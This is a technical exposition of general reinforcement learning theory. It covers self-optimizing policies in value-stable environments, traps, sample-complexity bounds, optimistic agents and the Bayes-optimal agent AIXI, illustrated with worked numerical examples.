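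The agent takes the first environment on the list as its working hypothesis and follows the optimal policy for it until the average reward is close to that environment's optimum. It then tests the next environment on the list with a higher optimum by following that environment's optimal policy. If the rewards fall clearly behind what the tested environment would give, the agent discards it and moves on to the next candidate.

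Suppose the optimum is 0.5 under the working hypothesis and 0.8 under the rival, and the test begins at step $k$. If the rewards stay at the level expected under the rival, the agent continues until step $3k$, when its overall average is about $(0.5k+0.8\cdot2k)/3k=0.7$. It then returns to the working hypothesis until its average is even closer to 0.5 than before, and tests the rival again. If the working hypothesis were true, no policy could have an upper average above 0.5, so the rival could pass only finitely many such tests. Repeated testing therefore eliminates one of the two hypotheses.

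Whenever the working hypothesis fails, the agent adopts the first environment on the list that is still consistent with the history. If the optimal average reward under a false hypothesis is too high, the hypothesis fails because the agent does not receive the predicted rewards. If it is too low, the hypothesis fails when the agent tests the true environment as an alternative. If it is correct, the agent either earns that average or refutes the hypothesis. From some step on, the working hypothesis is the true environment or one that the agent's history cannot distinguish from it.

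The tests never end, because the list may contain infinitely many environments with higher optima, but value-stability limits how much reward the agent loses in each test. In a test that starts at step $k$, it loses roughly the rival's recovery allowance, which it must use up before it can reject the rival, plus the reward lost while recovering in the true environment. If both are $\sqrt k$, the agent loses about 2,000 in a test at step 1,000,000, or 0.002 per step so far. The agent knows how much reward it can lose while recovering in each environment on its list, so it can delay each test until the loss per step is small enough. If recovery lost $k$, delay would not help, because the loss per step would not shrink.

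### Testing random environments

A history rarely rules out a random environment completely. Ryabko and Hutter therefore form a mixture $\xi$ of all environments in the class, with any positive weights, and keep an environment $\nu$ under consideration only while

$$\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}\ge\alpha ,$$

where $\nu(h)$ and $\xi(h)$ are the probabilities that $\nu$ and $\xi$ give to the observations and rewards in the history $h$, given the agent's actions. Suppose a lever pays with probability 0.8 or 0.5, and each hypothesis has weight 1/2. After 8 payouts in 10 pulls, the ratio is 1.75 for the hypothesis 0.8 and 0.25 for 0.5. After 16 payouts in 20 pulls, the ratio for 0.5 has fallen to 0.04.

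For the true environment, the ratio stays above some positive number with probability 1, but the agent doesn't know that number in advance. It therefore lowers the threshold through 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, moving to the next value each time the working hypothesis fails. The list repeats every environment infinitely often, so if an early threshold wrongly excludes the true environment, the agent can return to it later. The ratio tends to 0 for any environment that is singular with respect to the true one, meaning that some event has probability 1 under one of them and 0 under the other. Ryabko and Hutter show that if the agent kept alternating between a working hypothesis and a rival forever, at least one of the two would be singular with respect to the true environment, so the agent eventually excludes it.

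The ratio $\nu(h)/\xi(h)$ equals the posterior weight of $\nu$ divided by its prior weight. The agent therefore does the same calculation as a Bayesian with a countable prior, but uses the result only to discard hypotheses. It explores according to an explicit schedule of tests, so it is not Bayes-optimal by construction.

### When recovery is slow or impossible

Recoverability alone is enough for a weaker result. Every countable class of recoverable environments has an upper self-optimizing policy, whose average repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the best upper average. The agent goes through the environments in an order that repeats each one infinitely often. It follows each environment's optimal policy until its average is within a given margin of that environment's optimum or the likelihood ratio falls below the current threshold, then moves on with a smaller margin. When the true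 environment comes up, the agent can take as long as it needs to recover, but its average can drop again afterwards.

For environments with traps, the benchmark is the worst-case optimal value, the highest average reward still attainable after every finite history. For example, if a robot can earn 1 per step, but at most 0.6 once it has broken its arm, its worst-case optimal value is 0.6. The damaged robot must still learn how to earn 0.6, and it may make further mistakes that it can undo. An environment is worst-case value-stable if the loss from such mistakes grows more slowly than their number. Every countable class of these environments has a policy whose lower average reaches the worst-case optimal value in each of them.

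An agent that meets this standard may still have broken its arm unnecessarily. Ryabko and Hutter also proved a version for upper averages, which requires only that, after every history, some policy achieves the highest possible upper average. This version doesn't limit how much reward is lost during recovery.

### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation, called the state, and the action. Ryabko and Hutter call the process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. They prove that every ergodic Markov decision process with finitely many states is value-stable.

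The proof relies on a fixed upper limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other. If this limit is 50 steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent expects to lose at most 50 in getting back to a good state, whether it has gone wrong for ten steps or a million. Ryabko and Hutter can set $d_\nu$ to 0, because the term $n\varepsilon$ exceeds any fixed loss once $n$ is large.

The result partly extends to processes whose state the agent cannot see. An environment with finitely many hidden states is value-stable if some policy visits every state infinitely often and every possible reward has positive probability in every state under every action. More generally, an environment is value-stable if, during recovery, the expected loss from the first $k$ steps grows more slowly than $k$ and the dependence between rewards $k$ steps apart decreases as fast as $1/k^{1+\varepsilon}$ for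 some positive $\varepsilon$.

### A bandit with infinitely many arms

Value-stability also covers environments that no finite set of states can describe. Ryabko and Hutter's example is a bandit with arms numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where arm $i$ gives a reward of 1 with probability $\delta_i$ and 0 otherwise. The agent starts at arm 0 and can pull the current arm, move up to the next arm, or move down. Moving gives no reward.

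The best long-run average reward is the least upper bound of the $\delta_i$, even if no single arm attains it. For instance, if $\delta_i=1-1/(i+2)$, arm 0 gives a reward with probability 1/2, arm 1 with probability 2/3, and no arm with probability 1. An agent can still average 1 by moving to higher arms more and more slowly. If it has reached only arm $\sqrt t$ by step $t$, the share of its time spent moving tends to zero.

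Whether the environment is value-stable depends on what moving down does. Suppose one move down returns the agent to arm 0. An optimal agent can move up so slowly that it is never beyond arm $\sqrt t$ at step $t$. After 10,000 steps, another agent can catch up with it from any position with one move down and at most 100 moves up. In general, recovering after $t$ steps takes about $\sqrt t$ moves, so the environment is value-stable whatever the $\delta_i$ are.

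If each move down goes back only one arm, the environment is still recoverable but need not be value-stable. Suppose arm 0 always gives a reward and the other arms never do. An agent that has gone up for $k$ steps then needs $k$ more steps without reward to get back. Both versions of the bandit have infinitely many states and the same arms.

### Why recovery must be fast

The condition that the recovery loss grow more slowly than $k$ cannot be relaxed to allow linear growth, because Ryabko and Hutter construct a countable class in which the loss is proportional to $k$ and no policy is self-optimizing.

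The agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and observes only its rewards. In the environment $\nu_0$, action $a$ always gives reward 1 and $b$ always gives reward 0. In the environment $\nu_s$, for each $s\ge1$, action $a$ also always gives reward 1, but $b$ gives reward 2 if the agent has taken $a$ at least $s$ times and its longest unbroken run of $b$ is longer than the number of times it has taken $a$. Otherwise $b$ gives reward 0.

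The best average reward is 1 in $\nu_0$ and 2 in every $\nu_s$. An agent in $\nu_s$ that has taken $a$ 1,000 times, with $s$ at most 1,000, can still get the higher reward by taking $b$ about 1,000 times without reward and then continuing with $b$ forever. The agent can always recover, but after $k$ steps it may lose reward of order $k$ in doing so.

Suppose a policy is self-optimizing in every $\nu_s$ with $s\ge1$. It must eventually receive a reward of 2 in each of them. Before that point, it has taken $b$ more often than $a$, has taken $a$ at least $s$ times, and has seen the same rewards as in $\nu_0$. It therefore takes the same actions in $\nu_0$, where its average reward at that point is below 1/2. This happens for every $s$, so its average in $\nu_0$ falls below 1/2 infinitely often, although the optimum is 1.

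All these environments are recoverable, so an upper self-optimizing policy exists for the class. In $\nu_0$, an agent following such a policy might take $a$ 1,000 times, try $b$ 1,001 times without success and then take $a$ another 100,000 times, which raises its average to 0.99. But the next trial of $b$ requires a run of more than 101,000 $b$'s, which brings the average below 1/2 again.

The same example shows why $\varphi_\nu$ must not depend on the history. If it could, we could set $d_\nu = 0$ and keep $\varphi_\nu$ at 1 until the agent had time to recover from its particular history. The environments $\nu_s$ would then satisfy the definition, and the theorem would be false.

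### A class can be learnable without value-stability

If we remove $\nu_0$ from the class, a self-optimizing policy exists. The agent takes $a$ once, then a run of $b$, and repeats this with longer and longer runs until $b$ yields a reward of 2. It then takes $b$ forever. In $\nu_s$ this happens after finitely many steps, so the search does not affect the long-run average. None of the remaining environments is value-stable, so value-stability, though sufficient, is not necessary.

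Adding $\nu_0$ makes the class unlearnable, although $\nu_0$ is value-stable and trivial to learn alone. The union of two learnable classes can therefore be unlearnable, even if every environment in it is recoverable. This cannot happen in prediction under either of Ryabko's two standards, since an equal mixture of a predictor for each class works for both. Whether a class is learnable also depends on which environments occur in it together, so a condition on individual environments, such as value-stability, cannot fully determine it.

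### The role of countability

An uncountable class may have no self-optimizing policy even if every environment in it is value-stable. Suppose the agent must predict the next symbol of a fixed binary sequence and receives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Each sequence defines a passive environment, and mistakes have no effect on later rewards, so all these environments are value-stable with $d_\nu=1$. But for every deterministic policy, there is a sequence on which all its predictions are wrong. The class of all sequences therefore has no self-optimizing policy.

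Yet some uncountable classes are learnable. Ryabko and Hutter point to existing learning algorithms for all finite ergodic Markov decision processes, whose probabilities can be any real numbers. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes a somewhat larger family, the weakly communicating processes, as the most general set of Markov decision processes with a known algorithm for finding a policy with the best average reward from a single uninterrupted run. In a weakly communicating process, the agent can get from any state to any other, except states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

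In related work, the agent learns what to treat as the state. It has a set of maps from histories to states, and under at least one of them the environment is a Markov decision process with unknown probabilities. Each map therefore represents an uncountable family of environments. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) cites an earlier algorithm whose regret after $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt m\,T^{2/3}$ for $m$ maps, so the regret per step tends to 0. *Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) extends this to a countably infinite set of maps. According to *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an uncountable set of maps would require "some heavy assumptions".

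### Classes that finitely many environments can approximate

For discounted reward, one can replace countability by a condition on how well finitely many environments approximate the class. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two environments by the largest difference in value over all policies and histories:

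$$D(\nu_1,\nu_2)=\sup_{h,\pi}\bigl|V^\pi_{\nu_1}(h)-V^\pi_{\nu_2}(h)\bigr|.$$

If a class is compact under this distance, finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover it for every $\varepsilon$. The class of all bandits with two levers is uncountable but has such covers. With a discount of 0.9 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, changing each lever's probability by at most 0.001 changes the value of any policy by at most 0.01. A grid of 500 probabilities per lever therefore gives 250,000 bandits, and every two-lever bandit is within 0.01 of at least one of them.

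The class of all binary sequences has no such finite cover. If two sequences differ at some step, a policy that always predicts the first sequence correctly has, just before that step, value 1 in the first environment and at most 0.9 in the second. The two environments are therefore at least 0.1 apart, so a ball of radius 0.04 can contain only one sequence. The class of computable sequences has no such finite cover either, although it is countable.

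Lattimore and colleagues count the steps at which the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best value still attainable from its own history. They first define their algorithm, MERL, for a finite class of environments. At each step, MERL finds the policy and the pair of remaining environments for which the two predicted values differ most. If the difference is large, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward with both predictions. It discards an environment once that environment's accumulated prediction errors are too large to be chance. If the largest difference is small, MERL follows the optimal policy for any one of the remaining environments.

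For $N$ environments and geometric discounting, the number of poor steps is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is a gap in the discounted sum without rescaling. For a compact class, $N$ becomes the number of balls in the cover. Lattimore and colleagues also give classes for which no algorithm can do better except in the logarithmic factors. For structured classes the bound can be very weak, because one observation may be evidence about many environments at once. For Markov decision processes, the size of the cover grows exponentially with the number of states, whereas specialised algorithms need at most a quadratic number of steps.

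Without compactness, there may be no bound that holds for the whole class. For example, for every policy and every number $n$, some computable sequence makes the policy's first $n$ predictions wrong. Ryabko and Hutter's theorem still provides a self-optimizing policy, because the class of computable sequences is countable and value-stable, but the time the policy needs depends on the sequence.

A compact class can still contain traps. The class containing only the pit and the garden is finite, so the bound for MERL applies to it. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, MERL goes through the door, because what follows differs sharply between the two environments. If the environment is the pit, MERL then counts as optimal at every later step. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm designed only to minimise the number of poor steps might deliberately enter a trap, and they blame the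 criterion for this.

### Optimistic agents

Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) uses a simpler rule for exploration. The agent picks the environment in which it could achieve the highest value, among those still consistent with the history, and follows the optimal policy for that environment. If the class is finite and deterministic, the agent acts optimally from some step on.

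Each contradiction eliminates at least one environment, so only finitely many contradictions can occur. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the rewards it expects. The true environment is still among the candidates, so the best value attainable in it cannot exceed the value the agent expects and gets. With ten environments and a discount of 0.9, the agent's rescaled value falls more than 0.01 below the best attainable on at most 460 steps.

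In random environments, the optimistic agent excludes a hypothesis only when its likelihood falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest likelihood in the class. The earlier agent gave up on a lever after one unlucky pull, when the lever's success probability was either 0.8 or 0.3. After that failure, the ratio of the likelihood of 0.8 to that of 0.3 is $0.2/0.7$, or about 0.29. An optimistic agent with $z=0.01$ would pull again, because 0.29 is above $z$. If 0.8 is correct, the probability that the agent ever excludes it is at most 0.01.

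Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to uncountable classes that are compact in total variation. The likelihood ratios between members and the true environment must also converge, and the agent needs a margin of error that shrinks to 0 but keeps the true environment among the candidates with the required probability. An agent that only has to come within a fixed distance of the optimum can use the centres of a finite cover instead.

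Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, treat countable classes by starting with a finite set of environments and gradually adding more. A budget $N(t)$ limits how many environments the agent may have added by step $t$. If the environments are deterministic and the agent values only its next reward, it makes at most $N(t)$ errors by step $t$, plus a constant no larger than the number of steps before the true environment joined the set. With a budget of $\sqrt t$, the bound after a million steps is 1,000 errors plus that constant. A slower-growing budget reduces $N(t)$ but may increase the constant by delaying when the true environment is added. For random environments, Sunehag and Hutter could not show that the average number of errors tends to 0.

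They also remark that the method extends to separable classes. A class is separable if, for every radius, countably many balls of that radius can cover it. All countable classes and all compact classes are separable. The class of all binary sequences is not, because it contains uncountably many environments that are at least 0.1 apart from one another.

All these guarantees compare the agent's value with the best value still attainable from its own history. Sunehag and Hutter consider them more directly meaningful in environments where the agent can always recover, such as value-stable environments. Elsewhere, they suggest ruling out every action that would lead to disaster in some candidate environment and choosing optimistically among the rest. If the candidates were the pit and the garden, such an agent would stay on the ledge and earn 0.5 forever, even if the true environment were the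 garden.

### The missing characterisation

In 2008 Ryabko and Hutter wrote that perhaps their main open problem was to find out when countability can be dropped. They also asked for a necessary and sufficient condition for a self-optimizing policy to exist, and noted that the problem was unsolved even for passive environments. *Exploration Potential* gives a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality, but it measures how well a given agent has explored a class and does not determine which classes have an optimal agent. No one appears to have characterised those classes yet for environments that may depend on the whole history.

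Recent results suggest that there may be no simple characterization of these classes. In classification, where a learner assigns one of two labels to each input, a number called the VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* that no similar dimension determines learnability for bandits, where the learner knows a class of possible reward functions and must find a nearly best action in few trials. Their proof covers any dimension for which a finite set of actions and reward functions is enough to show that its value is high, which includes all the standard dimensions.

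The proof takes a class with high dimension and adds one action, whose reward encodes which of the other actions is best. The learner needs only two trials, one of the new action and one of the action it identifies. The class is now easy to learn, but its dimension is still high because the finite set that proved it high remains. Brukhim and colleagues also cite a bandit problem whose learnability is not settled by the standard axioms of set theory.

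These results concern the number of trials needed to learn, and they allow arbitrarily large sets of actions. In the general theory of agents, the set of actions is finite and there is no limit on how long a self-optimizing policy may take to learn, so the theorem does not rule out a characterisation of the classes that allow an optimal learner in that setting.

*Learning with Simulators* (2026) studies dependence on the past in a prediction problem where the learner must label a series of inputs. If the labels may depend arbitrarily on the whole series of inputs, including later ones, no class of infinite Littlestone dimension is learnable. For such a class, there are arbitrarily deep binary trees of inputs in which every path of labels agrees with some member of the class. When a path through a tree of depth $T$ is chosen at random, every learner has expected regret of at least $T/2$. The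 class of all binary sequences fails for much the same reason. However, the paper's result concerns regret in prediction and does not cover agents whose actions change their later rewards.

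## Hutter's Bayes-optimal agent

Hutter's Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward under its mixture, without the explicit schedule of tests that Ryabko and Hutter's self-optimizing policy uses to explore. In 2002, Hutter gave a short proof that if some learner approaches the best average reward in every environment of a countable class as its lifespan grows, then the Bayes-optimal agent does too, whatever positive weights its prior gives the environments. This guarantee is far more sensitive to small prior weights than the one for prediction.

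### Planning under a mixture

A percept $e_t$ is an observation together with its reward. After any history and action, the mixture environment $\xi$ assigns each possible next percept the posterior-weighted average of its probabilities under all environments in the class. The agent can therefore plan as if $\xi$ were a known environment.

For a lifespan of $m$ cycles, the agent plans backwards. In the last cycle, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. In the cycle before, the agent considers each action in turn and averages over the percepts that might follow, counting both the immediate reward and the best reward it could then expect from the last cycle. Continuing back to the first cycle gives an alternating series of maxima over actions and averages over percepts, known as expectimax:

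$$V^*_{\xi,m}=\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_1+\cdots+r_m)\,\xi(e_1\ldots e_m\mid a_1\ldots a_m).$$

The order matters because the agent chooses $a_2$ after it has seen $e_1$ but before it sees $e_2$.

Suppose a gambling machine has two levers and the agent has two pulls. The right lever always pays 0.55. The left lever pays 1 with probability 0.9 in the "generous" environment and 0.1 in the "stingy" one, and otherwise pays 0. Each environment has weight 0.5.

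| First pull and result | Probability | Weight of "generous" afterwards | Expected second reward, left | Second reward, right | Best second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, pays 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Left, pays 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Right, pays 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Starting with the right lever gives a total of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. Starting with the left lever gives an expected total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.185. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore starts with the left lever, even though that lever has a lower expected immediate reward, because the result helps the agent choose its second pull. If the agent had to fix both pulls in advance, it could not use that result, and its best plan would be to pull the right lever twice.

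How much the agent explores depends on its prior and its lifespan. If "generous" has a weight of only 0.3, starting with the left lever gives an expected total of 0.953 over two pulls, compared with 1.1 from the right lever alone, so the agent pulls the right lever both times. With ten pulls, the agent does better by trying the left lever first. Even a simple plan, in which it keeps pulling the left lever if the first pull gives a reward and otherwise switches to the right lever for the remaining pulls, has an expected total of 5.86, compared with 5.5 from the right lever alone.

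With equal weights, the best policy for two pulls earns 1.765 in the generous environment and 0.605 in the stingy one, an average of 1.185. An agent that knew the environment could earn 1.8 in the generous one and 1.1 in the stingy one, an average of 1.45. Not knowing the environment therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.265.

### AIXI

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a particular class and prior. Hutter argues that including every conceivable environment leads at best to negative results, so he assumes only that the environment has some structure that a program can describe. He follows Occam's razor in giving simpler environments more weight. If $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment $\nu$ on a fixed universal computer, then the weight of $\nu$ is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$. If one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's,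 the first environment has about a thousandth of the second's weight.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the exact class as the "lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures". "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can compute lower bounds that converge to the probabilities, possibly without any way to tell how close they are. "Chronological" means that percepts do not depend on later actions. In a semimeasure, the probabilities may add up to less than 1, which allows for programs that stop producing output.

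One can also define AIXI directly in terms of programs. In cycle $k$, with the past actions and percepts fixed, it takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The inner sum covers every program $q$ that outputs exactly these percepts when it receives these actions, so it excludes any program whose output differs from the agent's actual history. The length of $q$ is $\ell(q)$. Each program is deterministic, but AIXI can also handle random environments because, as *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) points out, the formula is equivalent to one that mixes over probabilistic environments.

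By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses that AIXI is optimal only in this sense, and that other agents can earn more reward in some environments.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the inner sum covers all programs, and no algorithm can always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually output the required percepts. Running more programs for longer improves the estimate of the sum but may never reveal the size of the remaining error. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no algorithm can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. If two actions have almost the same value, for example, the estimates may keep changing which one looks better. An algorithm can settle on an action if the agent only has to come within a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ of the highest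 expected reward. The 2015 result contradicts Hutter's lecture course, which describes AIXI's actions as computable at least in the limit, though with the slowest possible convergence.

For a finite class of computable environments, an agent can calculate the Bayes-optimal action exactly, but the time needed grows exponentially with its lifespan. With two actions and two percepts, planning 20 cycles ahead involves about a trillion histories. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* uses a smaller class, in which the next percept depends on a limited stretch of recent history, and samples possible futures instead of checking them all. According to Hutter, the same program adapted to mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and Pacman without built-in knowledge of these tasks.

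### The self-optimizing theorem

Suppose a countable class of environments has a self-optimizing sequence of policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$, one for each lifespan $m$. By Hutter's theorem for finite lifespans, the Bayes-optimal policies for these lifespans also form a self-optimizing sequence, for every prior that gives each environment positive weight.

Let $\Delta_\nu(m)$ be the average shortfall of $\pi_m$ in the environment $\nu$, meaning the best possible expected reward per cycle minus the expected reward per cycle of $\pi_m$. Let $\Delta^\xi_\nu(m)$ be the Bayesian's average shortfall. If $\mu$ is the true environment, then

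$$w(\mu)\,\Delta^\xi_\mu(m)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\Delta^\xi_\nu(m)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu(m)\;\longrightarrow\;0.$$

The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative, so adding the other environments cannot decrease the total. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest prior-weighted reward of all policies, and therefore the lowest prior-weighted shortfall. Dividing by the fixed number $w(\mu)$ shows that the Bayesian's shortfall in $\mu$ tends to 0.

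The last sum may have infinitely many terms, so it need not tend to 0 just because each term does. But some finite set of environments carries at least 99.9 per cent of the prior weight. Once $m$ is large enough that every average shortfall in this set is below 0.001, the set contributes at most 0.001 to the sum. The other environments also contribute at most 0.001, because no average shortfall exceeds 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The same argument works for any positive margin, so the sum tends to 0.

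The machine with two levers illustrates the inequalities, using totals over two pulls instead of averages. An agent that always pulls the right lever falls short by 0.7 in the generous environment and has no shortfall in the stingy one, so its weighted shortfall is 0.35. The Bayesian falls short by 0.035 in the generous environment and 0.495 in the stingy one, so its weighted shortfall is 0.265. The Bayesian does worse than the always-right agent in the stingy environment, but its shortfall there is within the theorem's bound of 0.35/0.5 = 0.7.

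The theorem needs no assumption about the structure of the environments. Its proof depends on countability, because a prior over an uncountable class may give the true environment weight 0, which makes the first inequality vacuous. Hutter reports that most of his results still hold in some form for smoothly parameterised families, under mild conditions.

### Where the premise holds

The theorem applies to ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Hutter outlines a comparison policy that acts at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ cycles, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. Random actions are enough to explore such a process because any state can be reached from any other, with positive probability, by a short sequence of actions.

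With a lifespan of one million cycles, the random phase lasts 10,000 cycles and loses at most one per cent of the attainable reward. The error in the estimates is of order $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01. For a lifespan of $m$ cycles, the losses from the random phase and from estimation error are both of order $m^{-1/3}$, so the comparison sequence is self-optimizing. The Bayes-optimal sequence is therefore self-optimizing for any countable class of these processes, such as all those with rational probabilities.

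The Bayesian agent does not follow a two-phase plan. A mixture of Markov decision processes is generally not a Markov decision process, because earlier observations give evidence about which process the agent is in. The Bayes-optimal action can therefore depend on the whole history, even though each process has an optimal policy for long-run average reward that depends only on the current state.

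AIXI's class, the class of all computable environments, does not satisfy the theorem's premise, because it contains both environments of Hutter's two-action trap and no sequence of policies does well in both. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that AIXI is self-optimizing in this class, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* counts self-optimization among the properties that AIXI shares with other Bayes-optimal agents.

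Ryabko and Hutter's theorem on value-stable environments does not always supply the comparison policies either, because it uses a different benchmark. Suppose that in each of two environments, one first action leads to the saving environment described earlier and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever, with the actions' effects swapped between the two environments. Every policy has a limiting average of 0 in both, so both environments are value-stable and every policy is self-optimizing in Ryabko and Hutter's sense. For a fixed lifespan, however, the right first action makes an average of about 0.5 possible, and no policy can choose the right first action in both environments.

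This mismatch disappears if the best average over $m$ cycles tends to the best limiting average in every environment of the class. A single policy that is self-optimizing in Ryabko and Hutter's sense can then serve as $\pi_m$ for every lifespan $m$, and the Bayes-optimal sequence is also self-optimizing.

### What a small weight costs an agent

The proof gives the bound

$$\Delta^\xi_\mu(m)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu(m).$$

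If the true environment has weight 1/1,000 and the comparison policies have a prior-weighted average shortfall of 0.0001, the Bayesian agent's shortfall is at most 0.1. For a predictor, the same weight adds at most 10 bits to the total log loss, or 0.00001 bits per step over a million steps.

The Bayesian can come very close to this bound. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. In the ordinary environment, which has weight 0.999, a second lever always gives 0. In the special environment, which has weight 0.001, the second lever gives 0 for its first 199 pulls and 0.6 from then on. The lifespan is one million cycles, and the comparison policy begins with 200 pulls of the second lever. In the ordinary environment, these pulls lower total reward by 100, or 0.0001 per cycle. In the special environment, the comparison policy is optimal and collects about 99,881 more reward than an agent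 that never tests the second lever.

Testing the second lever has a prior-weighted gain of 0.001 × 99,881, or about 99.88, and a prior-weighted loss of 0.999 × 100, or 99.90. Because the loss is larger, the Bayesian agent never tests the lever. Its average shortfall in the special environment is 0.09988, just below the bound of 0.0999.

With a lifespan of ten million cycles, the weighted gain rises to about 1,000 while the loss from testing stays the same, so the Bayesian does test. The theorem holds because a long enough lifespan can compensate for any fixed prior weight, however small, but that lifespan may be enormous. If the comparison shortfall is $m^{-1/3}$ in every environment, the bound falls to 0.1 after 8,000 cycles when the true environment has weight 1/2, but only after a trillion cycles when it has weight 1/1,000.

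In his lecture course, Hutter argues that one cannot expect a better general bound on the number of errors. His example is an environment in which only one of many actions is correct. Under AIXI's weights, the number of failures may be of order $2^{K(\mu)}$, or $1/w(\mu)$, whereas a predictor's extra log loss is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits. Information from other sources can reduce the number of failures, because after some experience the exponent becomes the length of the shortest program for the environment *given the history so far*. This length is small if, say, an earlier observation revealed the correct action.

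The factor $1/w(\mu)$ does not apply to the agent's forecasts. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* shows that, for a given sequence of actions, the mixture's total divergence from the true environment exceeds that of any member $\rho$ of the class by at most $\ln(1/w(\rho))$. This additive term also limits the reward lost when the agent only has to predict a sequence that its actions do not affect. For such tasks, Hutter bounds AIXI's average shortfall over $m$ cycles by a term of order $\sqrt{K(\mu)/m}$, which is about 0.003 for $K(\mu)=10$ and a million cycles, ignoring a constant factor. The factor $1/w(\mu)$ arises when the agent must give up reward to obtain evidence, because a small weight makes that evidence seem hardly worth obtaining.

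Ryabko's proof for average log loss therefore does not carry over to agents. It relies on components whose weights may shrink as the data grow. In the example given earlier, the weight falls to about $2^{-2n^{3/4}}$ at length $n$. For $n=10^8$, such a weight adds two million bits to the log loss, or only 0.02 bits per step. In Hutter's bound, the same weight would multiply the comparison shortfall by $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$. Unless the comparison policies were already almost perfect, the bound would exceed 1 and be useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

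### Discounted reward and the Bayesian's own history

To obtain a result about one agent instead of a different policy for each $m$, Hutter uses discounted future value. After a history $h$ of $t-1$ cycles, the argument is the same as before, but with posterior weights:

$$w(\mu\mid h)\bigl(V^*_\mu(h)-V^{\pi^\xi}_\mu(h)\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\bigl(V^*_\nu(h)-V^{\pi_t}_\nu(h)\bigr).$$

Here $\pi^\xi$ is the Bayes-optimal policy, and $\pi_t$ is a comparison policy that takes over at step $t$. The comparison policies need not form a consistent plan, so from step $t+1$ onward $\pi_{t+1}$ may choose different actions than $\pi_t$ would have.

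The bound would be useless if the posterior weight of the true environment could shrink to 0 as data accumulates. Hutter rules this out with the ratio of the prior weight to the posterior weight. In the true environment, the expected next value of this ratio never exceeds its present value. A non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite number with probability 1, so the posterior weight stays above some positive number. The same property implies that the posterior weight has at most a 1/100 chance of ever falling to a hundredth of the prior weight.

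The remaining condition is that the comparison policies' shortfalls must tend to 0, and here it matters which history one considers. Hutter's 2002 theorem allows arbitrary past actions, but its conclusion holds only for action histories that satisfy the premise. The corresponding theorem in his 2005 book does not make clear which policy generates the history. Stated explicitly, it says the following. Let a policy $\pi$ act in the true environment $\mu$, and suppose that for every $\nu$ in the class

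$$V^*_\nu(h_{t-1})-V^{\pi_t}_\nu(h_{t-1})\to0\qquad\text{with }\mu^\pi\text{-probability }1.$$

Then the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in $\mu$ also tends to 0 along the history that $\pi$ generates. If $\pi$ is an agent that explores thoroughly, the theorem shows only that the Bayesian would act almost optimally if it took over from that agent. Proving that the Bayesian is strongly asymptotically optimal on its own requires verifying the premise with $\pi=\pi^\xi$ for every $\mu$ in the class.

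This is demanding because the comparison policies must do well after a history that they did not choose. In the earlier example, the agent does not know whether the left lever pays with probability 0.8 or 0.3. It gives up on that lever after one failure and then pulls the right lever, which pays with probability 0.5, forever. A comparison policy might have explored both levers thoroughly from the beginning, but it has to start from a history with only one pull of the left lever and still come close to the optimum, whichever probability is correct.

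Whether the gaps can tend to 0 for both probabilities depends on the discount. Under geometric discounting they cannot, because even one pull of the wrong lever loses a fixed share of the value, no matter when it happens. With weights of $1/(t(t+1))$, the comparison policies can use longer and longer tests while the value lost to them still tends to 0, so the premise holds after every history, including the Bayesian agent's.

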